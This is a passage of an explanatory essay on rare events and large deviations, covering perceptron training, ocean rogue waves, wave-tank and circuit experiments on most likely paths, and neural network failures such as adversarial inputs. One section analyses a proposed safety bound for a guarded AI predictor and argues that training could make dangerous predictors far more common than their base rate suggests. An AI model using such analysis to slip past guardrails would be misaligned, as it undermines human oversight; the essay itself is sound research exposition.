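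Developers train real networks by adjusting the weights step by step, and neither theorem describes this process. According to Macci and colleagues, large deviation principles for training are a largely open problem.

### Rare solutions that training finds

The binary perceptron, a one-layer network, is a simple example of how training can depart from the typical case. It has N weights, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The task is to find weights that give prescribed random answers to αN random input patterns. For large N, solutions exist when α is below about 0.83.

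Several simple algorithms solve the problem for α up to about 0.69 to 0.75, in a time almost proportional to N. This is surprising because physicists had calculated that a typical solution is isolated, meaning that any other solution differs from it in a sizeable fraction of the weights. If solutions are isolated, one would expect a search that changes a few weights at a time to get stuck.

In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015), Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues explained the discrepancy with a form of tilting. They weighted each solution by the number of solutions at a chosen distance from it, raised to a power y. Increasing y makes solutions in crowded regions dominate the total. The calculation revealed dense clusters that contain an exponentially small share of all solutions, but nearly every setting of the network's weights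 in their cores is a solution. Starting from solutions that the algorithms had found, the team could change one weight at a time and travel a distance proportional to N without leaving the set of solutions.

The calculation used the replica method from physics, which does not amount to a proof. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly later proved that such a cluster exists when α is small, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports the same kind of cluster for weights with more than two possible values.

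The clusters were helpful, because when a second perceptron supplied the training labels, the solutions that algorithms found predicted new cases better than typical solutions did. The example also shows that a property can be exponentially rare among all networks that fit the data yet nearly universal among trained ones.

### A safety argument from rarity

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a safety argument that depends on dangerous networks being rare both before and after training. They propose an AI system that only assigns probabilities to statements. They call it disinterested because its developers would train it on a fixed data set and never reward it for what its predictions bring about. A guardrail would withhold a prediction if the system estimated that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too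 much. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with this guardrail, raises those odds beyond a set limit.

Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous in any band, when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands of equal loss. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. The proof takes a few lines of algebra once C is assumed to be finite, so the argument depends on whether C × R is small.

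R could be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail must miss the danger in 100 exchanges with each user. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this calculation only as a heuristic, and their theorem does not assume independence. If one flaw caused all the errors, the share would be as large as the share of predictors with that flaw.

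An appendix replaces independence with a large deviation assumption. Within a band, the share of predictors whose errors form a given harmful pattern is at most exp(−dΨ), where d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer and Ψ is a positive rate that the authors assume rather than derive for real networks. Other terms account for the number of harmful patterns, an uneven starting distribution and the effect of training.

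According to the paper, this exponent can collapse if harm-relevant errors line up with flat directions that contain much of the band's volume. Flat directions are changes to the predictor that barely affect its loss. The paper's simplest model shows how sensitive the exponent is. In it, a predictor's error is spread evenly over d = 10,000 directions, and the predictor counts as dangerous if at least 10% of its squared error lies in the harmful ones. The bound on the dangerous share is about e⁻⁷²² with 100 harmful directions and about 5% with 900.

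All the perceptron's solutions have zero loss, so they fall in one band. Dense clusters contain an exponentially small share of these solutions, but nearly all of the ones that the training algorithms find. C would have to grow exponentially with N to allow for this. The algorithms weren't rewarded for reaching dense clusters, which were just easier to find. This doesn't show that training favours harm, but it does show that C can be large even for a property that training doesn't reward.

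Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among random and trained networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

### One network or the average over many

Physicists average over a material's frozen randomness, such as the positions of its impurities, in two ways. An annealed average takes the mean of a probability, or of a sum over states, across all samples, and a few exceptional samples can dominate it. A quenched average takes the mean of that quantity's logarithm, which usually describes a typical sample. Baldassi and colleagues used a quenched average over the random patterns.

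Suppose one network in a million fails on every input, and each of the others fails on one input in 10¹². The annealed failure probability is about one in a million, while the quenched average corresponds to one in 10¹². Neither number is the failure rate of every network, so a company that has released one of these networks needs to know which kind it has.

The theorems for wide networks give annealed probabilities, which are averages over the random draw of the weights. The heavy tails in these theorems may not appear in any single network. Once its weights are fixed, a linear network of any depth computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if the inputs follow a bell curve, the output does too. The heavy tail in the linear case therefore comes entirely from differences between networks. The output of a single nonlinear network can have a heavier tail as its inputs vary, but these theorems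 do not determine that tail.

Bengio and colleagues' bound is also a probability over training runs. Like a factory's defect rate, it would be useful before anyone inspects the product. Once a network is in use, its weights are fixed, and the randomness comes from the prompts and the sampling of tokens. Researchers have begun to estimate probabilities for a given network from its weights, but so far mainly for networks with random weights.

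## Ocean records of rogue waves and the linear Gaussian model

Researchers have barely tested the theorems about random networks in the range where their predictions differ from a bell curve. Ocean waves allow a much stricter test of a theory of rare events, because sensors have recorded more than a billion waves, including about a hundred thousand rogue waves.

### A sea of independent wave trains

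In the simplest theory, the surface height of a rough sea is the sum of the heights of many regular wave trains, each with its own length, direction and random phase. The theory is linear, which means that the trains pass through one another unchanged. By the central limit theorem, the height of the surface at any point follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Oceanographers describe the roughness of the sea by the significant wave height Hs, which equals 4σ and is close to the average height of the highest third of the waves.

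Eight wave trains of equal size could never produce a wave higher than twice the significant wave height (2Hs). The linear Gaussian model nevertheless assumes that the height of the sea surface follows a bell curve exactly, which is a stronger assumption than the central limit theorem justifies.

To get wave heights, one also assumes that all the trains have nearly the same period (a narrow band). The surface then resembles a single regular wave whose amplitude A changes slowly. This wave is the sum of a cosine and a sine with independent bell-curve coefficients, each of variance σ², so A exceeds a with probability exp(−a²/(2σ²)). The height from crest to trough is 2A. Substituting σ = Hs/4 gives the Rayleigh law:

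P(height > H) = exp(−2(H/Hs)²)

A crest rises only A above still water, so it exceeds C with probability exp(−8(C/Hs)²).

| Height | Crest of equal rarity | Linear probability per wave | Average wait at ten-second periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Hs | 1Hs | 1 in 3,000 | 8 hours |
| 2.2Hs | 1.1Hs | 1 in 16,000 | 2 days |
| 2.5Hs | 1.25Hs | 1 in 270,000 | 1 month |
| 3Hs | 1.5Hs | 1 in 66 million | 21 years |

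Researchers usually call a wave rogue if its height exceeds 2Hs or 2.2Hs, or if its crest exceeds 1.25Hs. Under the linear model, a wave is about 90 times as likely to exceed the lower height threshold as the crest threshold. A rogue wave can be small, since a two-metre wave qualifies when Hs is just under a metre.

In the linear Gaussian model, a rogue wave comes from many small deviations. Many wave trains, none of them unusually large, happen to crest at the same place and moment. Long waves travel faster than short ones in deep water, so the trains drift into step and out again, a process oceanographers call dispersive focusing.

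### The Draupner wave

On 1 January 1995, a downward-pointing laser on the Draupner gas platform in the North Sea recorded a wave 25.6 m high, with a crest 18.5 m above still water. *What conditions led to the Draupner freak wave?* (Bidlot, Cavaleri and colleagues, 2016) gives the significant wave height, Hs, as almost 12 m. The wave's height was about 2.15Hs, which one wave in 10,000 would reach under the linear model. Its crest height was about 1.55Hs, which roughly one in 200 million would reach.

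The crest also surprised the engineers. In *A Possible Freak Wave Event Measured at the Draupner Jacket*, Sverre Haver of Statoil, the Norwegian oil company that measured the wave, compares it with the design values for the area. Engineers had estimated that a wave of about 27 m had a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and a crest of 19.5 m a 0.01% chance. The Draupner wave was below both values, but the engineers expected waves like it only in rougher seas. With Hs at 12 m, they expected the highest crest to be about 15 m.

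Before 1995, many people thought rogue waves were a sailors' myth, and operators' record-keeping made this belief hard to correct. *Field Measurements of Rogue Water Waves* (Christou and Ewans, 2014) explains that limited computer storage led operators to save averages such as Hs and discard the measured surface. Operators also often deleted rogue waves as instrument errors. The Draupner wave was hard to dismiss because it also left evidence on the platform, where it hit the underside of a deck. Popular accounts, including Scientific American's *Dangerous Rogue Waves Aren’t Random—They’re Predictable*, describe heavy equipment thrown about and warped steel. However, *The directional spreading of the Draupner wave and sea-state* (Adcock and Taylor) reports only minor damage to equipment below the main deck, and Haver recalls the same.

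Some giant waves in the records are errors. *Measuring a rogue?* (2022) examines one from a buoy off south-western Australia. The buoy moved sideways far too little for its vertical motion, and the two motions were out of step by nearly a quarter of a cycle more than in a real wave. The Draupner record showed none of the warning signs that the investigators derived from this case.

### Fewer high waves, more high crests

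In *Real-world rogue wave probabilities* (2021), Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum analysed about 1.5 billion waves from buoys at 158 sites around the coasts of the United States and its territories. Christou and Ewans used radars, lasers and other sensors on offshore platforms, mostly in the North Sea, and kept 122 million waves after quality checks.

| Quantity | Linear narrow-band prediction | Recorded |
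|---|---|---|
| Buoy waves higher than 2Hs | about 500,000 | about 100,000 |
| Platform waves higher than 2Hs | about 41,000 | at most a few thousand |
| Platform crests above 1.25Hs | 455 | 745 |

So the linear narrow-band model overstates how often waves exceed 2Hs and understates how often crests exceed 1.25Hs, even on the same platforms.

Instruments may explain part of the shortfall in heights. *FOWD* (2020), which describes the buoy data, warns that buoys can underestimate extreme waves. On the platforms, the quality checks passed 82% of ordinary 20-minute records but only 16% of those that appeared to contain a rogue wave, leaving 3,649 rogue-wave records. Even if all the rejected ones had been genuine, the total would have been about 23,000, still well below the prediction.

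The rejections matter more for the crests. Second-order theory, a correction to the linear model, predicts 1,980 rogue crests, and Christou and Ewans conclude that the truth lies between the two theories. But they checked the data partly by looking at each rogue wave and judging whether it was plausible, a step they call highly subjective. If all the rejected crests had been real and had passed at the ordinary rate, the count would have been roughly 3,800. This is an extreme case, since most were probably sensor errors, but the evidence that the linear model predicts too few rogue crests is stronger than the evidence that second-order theory predicts too many.

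The main reason for the missing high waves is the narrow-band assumption. In a real sea the trains have a range of periods, so the trough next to a very high crest is usually less deep than the crest is high. Let r be the correlation between the two. A formula due to Tayfun replaces the Rayleigh law with

P(height > H) = exp(−4(H/Hs)²/(1 + r))

At r = 1, Tayfun's formula reduces to the Rayleigh law. At r = 0.6, only one wave in 22,000 exceeds 2Hs. The formula still assumes that the surface is a linear sum with a Gaussian distribution, so finding fewer large waves than the Rayleigh law predicts is not evidence against linearity or Gaussian statistics.

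Häfner and colleagues found that r predicted rogue waves better than any of the other eleven sea measures they tried. The frequency of rogue waves rose from about 3 in 100,000 waves in the seas with the lowest r to 2 in 10,000 in those with the highest. Tayfun's formula gives these two frequencies at r ≈ 0.54 and r ≈ 0.88. Forecasters can calculate r from the wave spectrum, which describes how the sea's energy is divided among wave periods. For ordinary rogue heights, Hs alone is therefore too coarse a description, but adding r, which is also an averaged quantity, recovers much of the missing information.

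The same team later trained a small neural network on more than 700 years of buoy records and searched for a short formula that reproduced its predictions. *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model* (Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum, 2023) presents the resulting formula, whose exponent contains the term −12 + 3.8r. Tayfun's exponent for 2Hs is close to −12 + 4r when r is near 1, so the team had nearly rediscovered his result from data. The predicted frequency of rogue waves fell as low as one in 100,000 and reached the Rayleigh value only in the most extreme conditions. Steeper seas had more rogue waves in deep water but fewer in shallow water, probably because the tallest waves there break.

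### Why crests are higher than the linear model predicts

Real waves have sharp crests and flat troughs. To second order in steepness, a regular deep-water wave has the shape

a cos θ + ½ka² cos 2θ

where θ is the phase and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. The crest is a(1 + ½ka) above still water and the trough is a(1 − ½ka) below it. The height is still 2a, so this correction raises crests without changing heights. Oceanographers call the second term a bound wave, because it travels with the main wave instead of moving at its own speed.

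Small changes in crest height have large effects on a crest's probability. If steepening raises high crests by only 7%, crests above 1.25Hs become about five times as common. *Generation mechanism and prediction of an observed extreme rogue wave* (Gemmrich and Cicon, 2022) gives the same increase for typical seas. The effect is stronger for the largest waves, at 15–20% according to Georgia Tech's report on a 2025 study led by its engineer Francesco Fedele. An increase of this size raises the probability of the Draupner crest from the linear model's one in 200 million to between one in 2 million and one in 600,000.

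### Modulational instability

One explanation of rogue waves is that smaller waves combine by chance at one place and their crests steepen. The main alternative is modulational instability, in which a wave grows by taking energy from its neighbours.

Higher waves travel slightly faster than lower ones of the same length. If one patch in a regular train of deep-water waves is a little higher than the rest, its crests move faster, shortening the waves ahead of it and lengthening those behind. Energy moves faster in long waves than in short ones, so it gathers in the patch from both sides, making the patch grow and strengthening the effect.

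The Benjamin–Feir instability needs steep waves that stay in step for many periods. The Benjamin–Feir index is therefore the steepness of the sea divided by the relative width of its band of wave periods. The instability should be strong when the index is high.

Experimenters have produced rogue waves this way many times in long, narrow tanks, where all the waves travel in one direction. A real sea also has waves travelling at angles to one another, and these fall out of step sooner. Toffoli, Alberello and colleagues (2023), in *Observations of rogue seas in the Southern Ocean*, use a version of the index that allows for this by dividing it by 1 + 7R, where

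R = ½ × (spread in direction / relative spread in frequency)²

If the two spreads are equal, the index falls by a factor of 4.5. The index's contribution to heavy tails depends on its square, so that contribution falls by a factor of about 20. The seabed can also weaken the instability, as *On the formation of coastal rogue waves in water of variable depth* points out, and the North Sea around Draupner is only 70 m deep.

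### Evidence from the open sea

If modulational instability caused most rogue waves, they should be much more common when the Benjamin–Feir index is high, but both buoy studies found the index a poor predictor. In a 2025 study, Fedele's team found no evidence of the instability in 27,500 half-hour laser records from a North Sea platform, according to Georgia Tech. The records span 18 years but add up to only about a year and a half of measurement, far less than Christou and Ewans had. *Real world ocean rogue waves explained without the modulational instability* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of the Draupner wave and two others.

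Toffoli and colleagues have the best field evidence against the linear Gaussian model. In the winter of 2017 they filmed the Southern Ocean from an icebreaker with a pair of cameras and reconstructed the moving surface in three dimensions. They calculated the kurtosis of the surface heights, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are and equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. In young seas, where the wind was blowing faster than the waves travelled, the kurtosis reached 3.4. It returned to about 3 as the waves caught up with the wind.

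Bound waves cannot explain a kurtosis of 3.4. At a steepness of 0.08, near the lower end for these young seas, they add only about 0.04 by the standard formula. The kind of wave interactions that cause modulational instability add about 0.3 at the index the team measured, even after the correction for direction.

Kurtosis is hard to use as evidence, however, because a rogue wave itself raises it. When Christou and Ewans removed the rogue wave from each record and recalculated, the kurtosis returned to the ordinary range. Häfner and colleagues found that kurtosis lost nearly all its predictive value within three waves. Toffoli and colleagues averaged over a large patch of sea for half an hour, which reduces the effect of any single wave, but they did not count rogue waves over a long period. They extrapolated their largest crests from a curve fitted to the crests at one point, about 200 in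 each half hour.

Both sets of results may be right. The buoys were mostly near coasts in moderate seas, whereas the cameras recorded waves under strong wind. As the Benjamin–Feir index rose in the 2021 buoy study, rogue waves became more common in seas dominated by short waves and less common in seas dominated by swell (long waves that have left the wind that made them). Pooling all seas could therefore hide an instability that matters in a few of them. *On the shape and likelihood of oceanic rogue waves* also cites work by Waseda and others in which waves travelled in a narrower range of directions during sea states with rogue waves, as the instability would require.

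Ocean waves exchange energy. In *Revealing wave-wave resonant interactions in ocean wind waves*, Maestrini, Dematteis and colleagues (2025) identified the relevant kind of interaction, among groups of four waves, directly at sea. Their evidence concerns the transfer of energy between waves of different lengths and does not establish whether such interactions build many rogue waves.

### Crossing seas and the argument from overlap

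Another proposed cause is a crossing sea, in which two wave systems meet at an angle. Haver's spectrum for the Draupner record suggests two systems. *How rare is the Draupner wave event?* (2015), from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, reconstructs the weather and also finds local wind waves and swell present together after a small, intense storm. This is good evidence that the sea was mixed, but a single case cannot show that the mixture made the wave more likely.

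Christou and Ewans found rogue waves both in seas with one wave system and in seas with two. At the Goldeneye platform, only 189 of 743 rogue events had both wind waves and swell, so crossing seas cannot be the only cause. Testing whether they raise the risk requires comparing how often rogue waves occur in crossing seas and in ordinary seas.

The same gap weakens Christou and Ewans's broader claim that the state of the sea does not govern rogue waves. They argue that if a condition often occurs without a rogue wave, it cannot help produce one. But if a condition raised the frequency from one wave in 30,000 to one in 5,000, nearly all 20-minute records in that condition would still contain no rogue wave, and on a graph the rogue records would lie entirely among the ordinary ones. The buoy studies compared frequencies and found a difference of about this size. Christou and Ewans's own data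 also suggest that sea state matters, because their rogue waves came from narrower bands than the largest ordinary waves did.

Their evidence on how the waves form is stronger. At the moment of the crest, the phases of the different frequencies were more closely aligned in rogue waves than in the highest 1% of ordinary waves. The average rogue wave also had both a higher crest and a deeper trough, whereas second-order steepening makes troughs shallower. Both results fit chance focusing, although waves that grow by instability may also have aligned phases at their peak.

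### Waves beyond the reach of the records

In November 2020, a buoy off Vancouver Island recorded a wave 17.6 m high when the significant wave height (Hs) was 6.05 m. The wave's height was 2.9Hs and its crest was 1.98Hs. Gemmrich and Cicon believe these are probably the largest such ratios on record.

The waves in the buoy's ten-month record followed the standard model up to about 2.1 times the significant wave height (Hs). Higher waves were far more common than the model predicted. Extending the trend of the moderate waves gives a probability of one in 5 billion for the November wave's height and one in 10¹⁴, or once in 31 million years, for its crest. The Rayleigh law gives about one in 23 million for the height. It overestimates the frequency of ordinary rogue waves several times over, but its estimate for this wave is better than that of a curve fitted to the ordinary data.

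Gemmrich and Cicon then simulated random seas with the same spectra as the record. They steepened each wave with corrections up to fourth order and left out energy exchange between waves. The simulated rates of occurrence agreed well with the observed ones, including the rate for the extreme wave. Random focusing and steepening are therefore enough to produce such waves at the observed rate, but this agreement does not rule out a contribution from energy exchange.

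Any assessment of this wave should also account for selection, since the buoy attracted attention because of it. Second-order theory predicts a crest like it about once in 1,300 years. If all the seas resembled this one, 700 years of combined records from many buoys would have about a 40% chance of including at least one such crest. The single wave is therefore weaker evidence against second-order theory than its rarity at one buoy suggests.

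The 2023 buoy study included more than 100,000 rogue waves, but too few of the most extreme ones to model their frequency, so longer records would help. Häfner and colleagues propose fitting the parameters of a height distribution instead, which would mean extrapolating beyond the data. Their figures apply to one wave at one point, so the chance that a large ship meets a rogue wave on a long voyage is much higher.

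More single-point measurements of the surface from buoys and lasers would not settle the dispute over causes, because they miss most of what the surrounding waves did before the crest arrived. Experimenters can record that history in a wave tank and compare it with the most likely path.

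## Laboratory tests of the most likely path

To check a predicted path, an experimenter has to know what randomness enters the system and record what happens before each rare event. In a wave tank, a programmed paddle makes the waves, and probes along the tank record each group of waves as it grows.

### Calculating the likeliest precursor

Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) made the prediction before the laboratory test, in *Rogue Waves and Large Deviations in Deep Sea*. They looked for the most probable sea among all those that produce a giant wave some minutes later.

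They described the sea as a regular wave whose height changes slowly from place to place. The changing height is the envelope. A complex number u represents it, so that u can also record shifts in phase. For an observer who moves along with the waves, the nonlinear Schrödinger equation for the envelope is

∂u/∂t = −(i/8) ∂²u/∂x² − (i/2)|u|²u

in units based on the wavelength and period of the regular wave. (The equation has the same form as one in quantum mechanics, but it describes ordinary water here.) The first term on the right is dispersion, which makes wave groups spread out or come together. The second makes higher waves travel faster, and together the two terms produce modulational instability. The 2018 calculation used a modified version with extra terms for steeper waves and a wider range of wavelengths.

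The equation itself contains no noise, so all the randomness is in the starting sea. The team built each start from 23 wave trains on a 4.5 km stretch of water, with independent bell-curve amplitudes aₙ. They fitted the variances Cₙ to JONSWAP, a standard wave spectrum based on North Sea measurements. The most likely precursor minimises

½ Σ |aₙ|²/Cₙ − λ × (highest point of the envelope at time T)

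The first part of the expression measures how improbable the starting state is, and raising λ produces higher waves. The team minimised the whole expression over 45 adjustable numbers, improving the starting state step by step. The waves in the resulting precursor have ordinary heights but a very specific arrangement.

The team also ran a million simulations from random starting conditions and counted how many produced large waves. The two methods agreed over about five orders of magnitude in probability. For a sea with a significant wave height (Hs) of 3.3 m, the chance that the envelope exceeds 6 m somewhere on the stretch was about 10⁻¹⁰ at the start and 10⁻⁵ twenty minutes later. Even at the later time, a million runs contain only about ten such events, while the optimisation can be used for much rarer waves. The average of the simulated seas that reached 4.8 m also followed the calculated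 path.

On a much longer stretch of water, giant waves can arise in several places at once, so a calculation based on a single optimal wave underestimates the total probability. Dematteis and colleagues corrected for this by treating the water as N independent stretches, which gives a total probability of 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, where P is the probability for one stretch.

Both methods used the same equation and the same random initial conditions, so their agreement tests the optimisation but not whether the equation describes real water waves. *Rogue waves and large deviations for 2D pure gravity deep water waves* (2025) later proved a large deviation principle that justifies the calculation for weakly nonlinear waves.

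### Three seas in a wave tank

*Experimental Evidence of Hydrodynamic Instantons* (Dematteis, Grafke and colleagues, 2019) describes the test on real water, in a 270-metre tank at Marintek in Norway. A paddle generated random waves with JONSWAP spectra and independent phases, and 19 probes along the tank measured the surface 40 times a second. The waves were about 3.5 metres long, with a period of about 1.5 seconds.

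| Sea state | Hs | Nonlinearity ε | Crest threshold | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-linear | 11 cm | 0.15 | 1.0Hs | 78 |
| Intermediate | 13 cm | 1.13 | 1.1Hs | 99 |
| Highly nonlinear | 15 cm | 2.23 | 1.2Hs | 88 |

Here ε estimates the strength of the nonlinear term relative to dispersion. It is proportional to the square of the Benjamin–Feir index.

Each sea state ran for five 25-minute periods, or roughly 5,000 waves. Even with steepened crests, the linear model predicts fewer than ten crests above 1.0Hs in a record of this length, but the calmest sea had 78, and the paper does not explain why. The event counts are useful as sample sizes but poor evidence of how often such waves occur.

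To compare histories, the team selected every crest above the threshold at the probe 45 m from the paddle. They then traced each wave group back to the probes at 30 m and 10 m using the group's speed, corrected for the lopsided spectrum. Dematteis (2019), in *Large deviations for rare realizations of dynamical systems*, puts this speed 10–12% below the value for a single regular wave. The team aligned the records at their peaks and calculated the average and standard deviation at each probe.

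The researchers computed the instanton separately, from the spectrum and the required crest height, using the simpler form of the Schrödinger equation. In all three seas, it stayed very close to the average recorded wave at 10, 30 and 45 m. Individual waves varied little from the average near the peak but more at earlier points. The paper also shows a single wave from the highly nonlinear sea whose envelope had the same overall structure as the instanton.

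The match in the highly nonlinear sea is stronger evidence than the match in the quasi-linear sea. An older theorem gives the average shape around a high crest in any Gaussian sea, and the instanton reduces to this shape when the waves are linear. The agreement in the quasi-linear sea therefore mainly confirms that the waves were nearly Gaussian. No such theorem covers the highly nonlinear sea, where the linear prediction failed.

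The team had less success with probabilities. The predicted and measured distributions of surface height in the intermediate sea agreed reasonably well beyond the rogue-wave threshold. But some of the highest waves broke, which the equation does not allow for, and the team could not determine how accurate the predicted tail was.

### From chance focusing to self-focusing

The linear case is simple enough to solve by hand. Let aₙ be the height that wave train n contributes at the chosen place and time, with variance Cₙ. The contributions must add up to a crest of height z, and the exponent to minimise is Σ aₙ²/(2Cₙ). The solution is

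aₙ = z Cₙ/σ²

where σ² is the sum of the variances. Every train crests at the same point, and the more energetic ones contribute more. The exponent is z²/(2σ²), or 8(z/Hs)², the same as in the linear law for crests. If 89 trains had equal energy, a crest of 1.0Hs would require each to contribute only 0.42 standard deviations more than its average.

In the opposite limit, the nonlinear term dominates. The simple Schrödinger equation has an exact solution called the Peregrine soliton, in which one peak grows out of a regular wave train to three times the train's height and then disappears. Bertola and Tovbis had shown that a large, smooth hump in the envelope takes on this shape locally as it focuses. In the highly nonlinear sea, the instanton, the soliton and the average recorded envelope nearly coincided around the peak. Closer to the paddle, the recorded waves stayed close to the instanton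 but diverged from the soliton.

The soliton is determined by its height alone, whereas the instanton also depends on the spectrum. The soliton also describes a giant wave without indicating how likely one is. The optimisation is the same for every value of ε. It finds the mix of chance alignment and nonlinear growth most likely to produce the required crest, and in the intermediate sea the result had features of both.

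The waves grew over a characteristic length of about 9 m in the quasi-linear sea and 65 m in the highly nonlinear one. For ocean waves with a period of 12 seconds, these lengths correspond to roughly one minute and eight minutes of growth. A warning system based on precursors would therefore have much less time in a nearly linear sea.

### From the tank to the ocean

All the waves in the tank travelled in one direction, and no wind blew over them. The single direction probably matters most. If the highly nonlinear sea had equal relative spreads in direction and frequency, the correction that Toffoli and colleagues used for the Southern Ocean would divide its ε by about 20, to 0.11, below the value for the quasi-linear sea in the tank.

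Many real seas may be near the linear end of the range that the tank tests covered, which could explain why nonlinear focusing builds rogue waves in long tanks but most field records show little sign of it. The young, wind-driven seas of the Southern Ocean may be exceptions.

The instanton fits both mechanisms, so its success in the tank cannot show which is more important at sea. Dematteis and colleagues call this a difficult question, partly because the directional spectrum is hard to measure accurately. They see no obstacle to repeating the calculation with two horizontal dimensions, but their experiment did not test that case.

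The tank waves also started out Gaussian, as the theory assumes, because the paddle's program chose their phases independently. They then travelled only about 13 wavelengths before reaching the probe at 45 m, whereas ocean waves interact over far longer distances and have no such starting point. The 2018 calculation partly addresses this concern. Its probabilities stopped changing after about ten minutes in the 3.3 m sea and three minutes in a rougher one, and the last part of the optimal path no longer depended on how long before the peak the calculation began. The exact starting time is therefore unimportant within the model, but the model leaves out wind and breaking.

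### Escape paths in a circuit and a vibrating plate

Physicists had tested most likely paths in simpler systems long before the tank study. Luchinsky and McClintock (1997), in *Analogue experiments on irreversibility of classical fluctuations*, built an electronic circuit whose voltage x behaved like a particle in a potential with two valleys, at −1 and +1 volts, and drift x − x³. They fed in random noise and monitored the voltage, typically for weeks. Whenever it climbed from −1 to a chosen level such as −0.1, they saved the record of the climb and the return.

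The most common voltage at each moment closely followed the predicted path, and the climb was the return reversed in time. The experimenters then added a periodic force to take the circuit out of equilibrium. The climb and the return now had clearly different shapes, and both matched the theory. Because the noise came from an external generator, the experimenters could also average the noise itself during crossings from one valley to the other. The average noise matched the predicted push on the way up and was zero, within experimental error, on the way down.

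A third circuit had two variables. For certain end states, the theory predicts two equally likely paths, and the recorded histories included both.

The circuit tested whether a theory for vanishingly weak noise still works when the noise is strong enough to produce events within weeks. Because it was built to obey an equation, it could not show that other systems obey it. Chan, Dykman and Stambaugh (2008), in *Paths of fluctuation induced switching*, went further by using a tiny silicon plate that twisted back and forth on two thin rods. An oscillating voltage at about twice the plate's natural frequency gave it two stable vibrations, equal in size and opposite in phase. Added noise made it switch between them about once every ten seconds.

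The experimenters recorded more than 6,500 switches in one direction. The paths formed a narrow tube, and its centre agreed with the predicted path without any adjustable parameters. The climb to the pass differed from both the ordinary return path and the time-reversed return path, as the theory allows for a system driven from outside.

Chan and colleagues mapped the path of the plate's motion and ignored its timing, which blurs wherever the motion slows down. *Dynamics of Activated Escape, and Its Observation in a Semiconductor Laser* discusses the same difficulty for sudden drops in a laser's output and concludes that no single most likely history, with a definite time for each position, runs all the way over the barrier.

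### A particle for which the noise was too strong

Gladrow, Keyser and colleagues (2020) found a clear disagreement with the weak-noise formula in their experiment, reported in *Experimental measurement of relative path probabilities and stochastic actions*. They used light to create two energy valleys for a single particle, 500 nanometres across, in a water-filled channel. A camera recorded the particle's position a thousand times a second for about 104 minutes in total.

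The experimenters defined the probability of a path as the chance of staying inside a thin tube around it, then extrapolated to a tube of zero width. No recorded trajectory stayed inside the tube for a full 20-second crossing. They therefore joined short recorded pieces, keeping those that stayed inside and continuing from where they ended. This method works if the particle's future depends only on its present position, and they checked that this was approximately true.

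The most likely path they found disagreed with the one that minimises the Freidlin–Wentzell action A. It agreed very well with the path that minimises the Onsager–Machlup action, which has an extra term:

A/ε + ½ ∫ b′(x) dt

Here ε is again the noise strength and b′ is the slope of the drift. At the bottom of a valley b′ is negative, because the drift pushes a straying particle back. A particle can more easily stay close to a path that spends time there, so the extra term favours paths that wait near the bottom and then cross quickly.

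The result is consistent with Freidlin and Wentzell's theorem, which concerns the limit of weak noise, where A/ε usually outweighs the extra term. Whether noise is weak enough for the simpler formula depends on how long the event takes as well as on the temperature. Gladrow and colleagues calculated that the two paths agree even at room temperature if the crossing takes much less than about 14 seconds. For crossings longer than about 100 seconds, the paths differed even at the lowest temperatures the team considered, because a particle waiting near the bottom of a valley adds almost nothing to A, so the extra term still matters.

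## Neural network failures: many small deviations or one large one

Researchers who tested most likely paths in the laboratory could write an equation for their system and say where the noise entered. No such equation is available for the failures of a trained language model, but researchers can still ask whether, in a particular failure, many parts of the network each shifted a little or one part shifted a lot.

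### The largest share

The obvious way to tell many small deviations from one large one is to write the total deviation as a sum of contributions and divide the largest contribution by the total. The result is 0.1% if a thousand parts contribute equally, and close to 100% if the deviation comes from a single big jump. The parts could be weights, activations, tokens or features (properties of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French).

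Whether a failure looks like one large deviation or many small ones depends on which parts of the network one counts. A feature is often a pattern across thousands of activations, so one misfiring feature can account for nearly 100% of a failure while no single activation accounts for more than 0.1%. Contributions in a nonlinear network also do not simply add up, so researchers usually change one part at a time and measure how much of the failure appears or disappears.

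### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a network misread it. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and co-workers explained such inputs with a linear argument. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of d inputs with weights wᵢ. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative, moves the sum by

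ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

For a fixed typical weight size, the largest possible change in a weighted sum of d inputs grows in proportion to d, even if no single input changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is also 0.01, the sum can change by about 15, with each input contributing less than one part in 100,000 of that change.

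Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less. With random signs, the movement is typically about 0.04, because the changes mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that random signs achieve even a tenth of the full movement is at most e⁻⁷⁵³. Adversarial inputs are thus a clear case of many small deviations, but they come from a search and would essentially never occur by chance. The attack's rules also require many small deviations, because only a combined shift can succeed if no input may change by more than ε.

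### Interference between features

Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and there are too many features for all the directions to be perpendicular. Reading one feature therefore also picks up a little of every other active feature.

A simple model gives a bound on this interference. Let each direction have d coordinates, each +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and let s other features be active at strength 1. The error in reading a feature is a sum of sd random signs divided by d, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

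P(error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²d/(2s))

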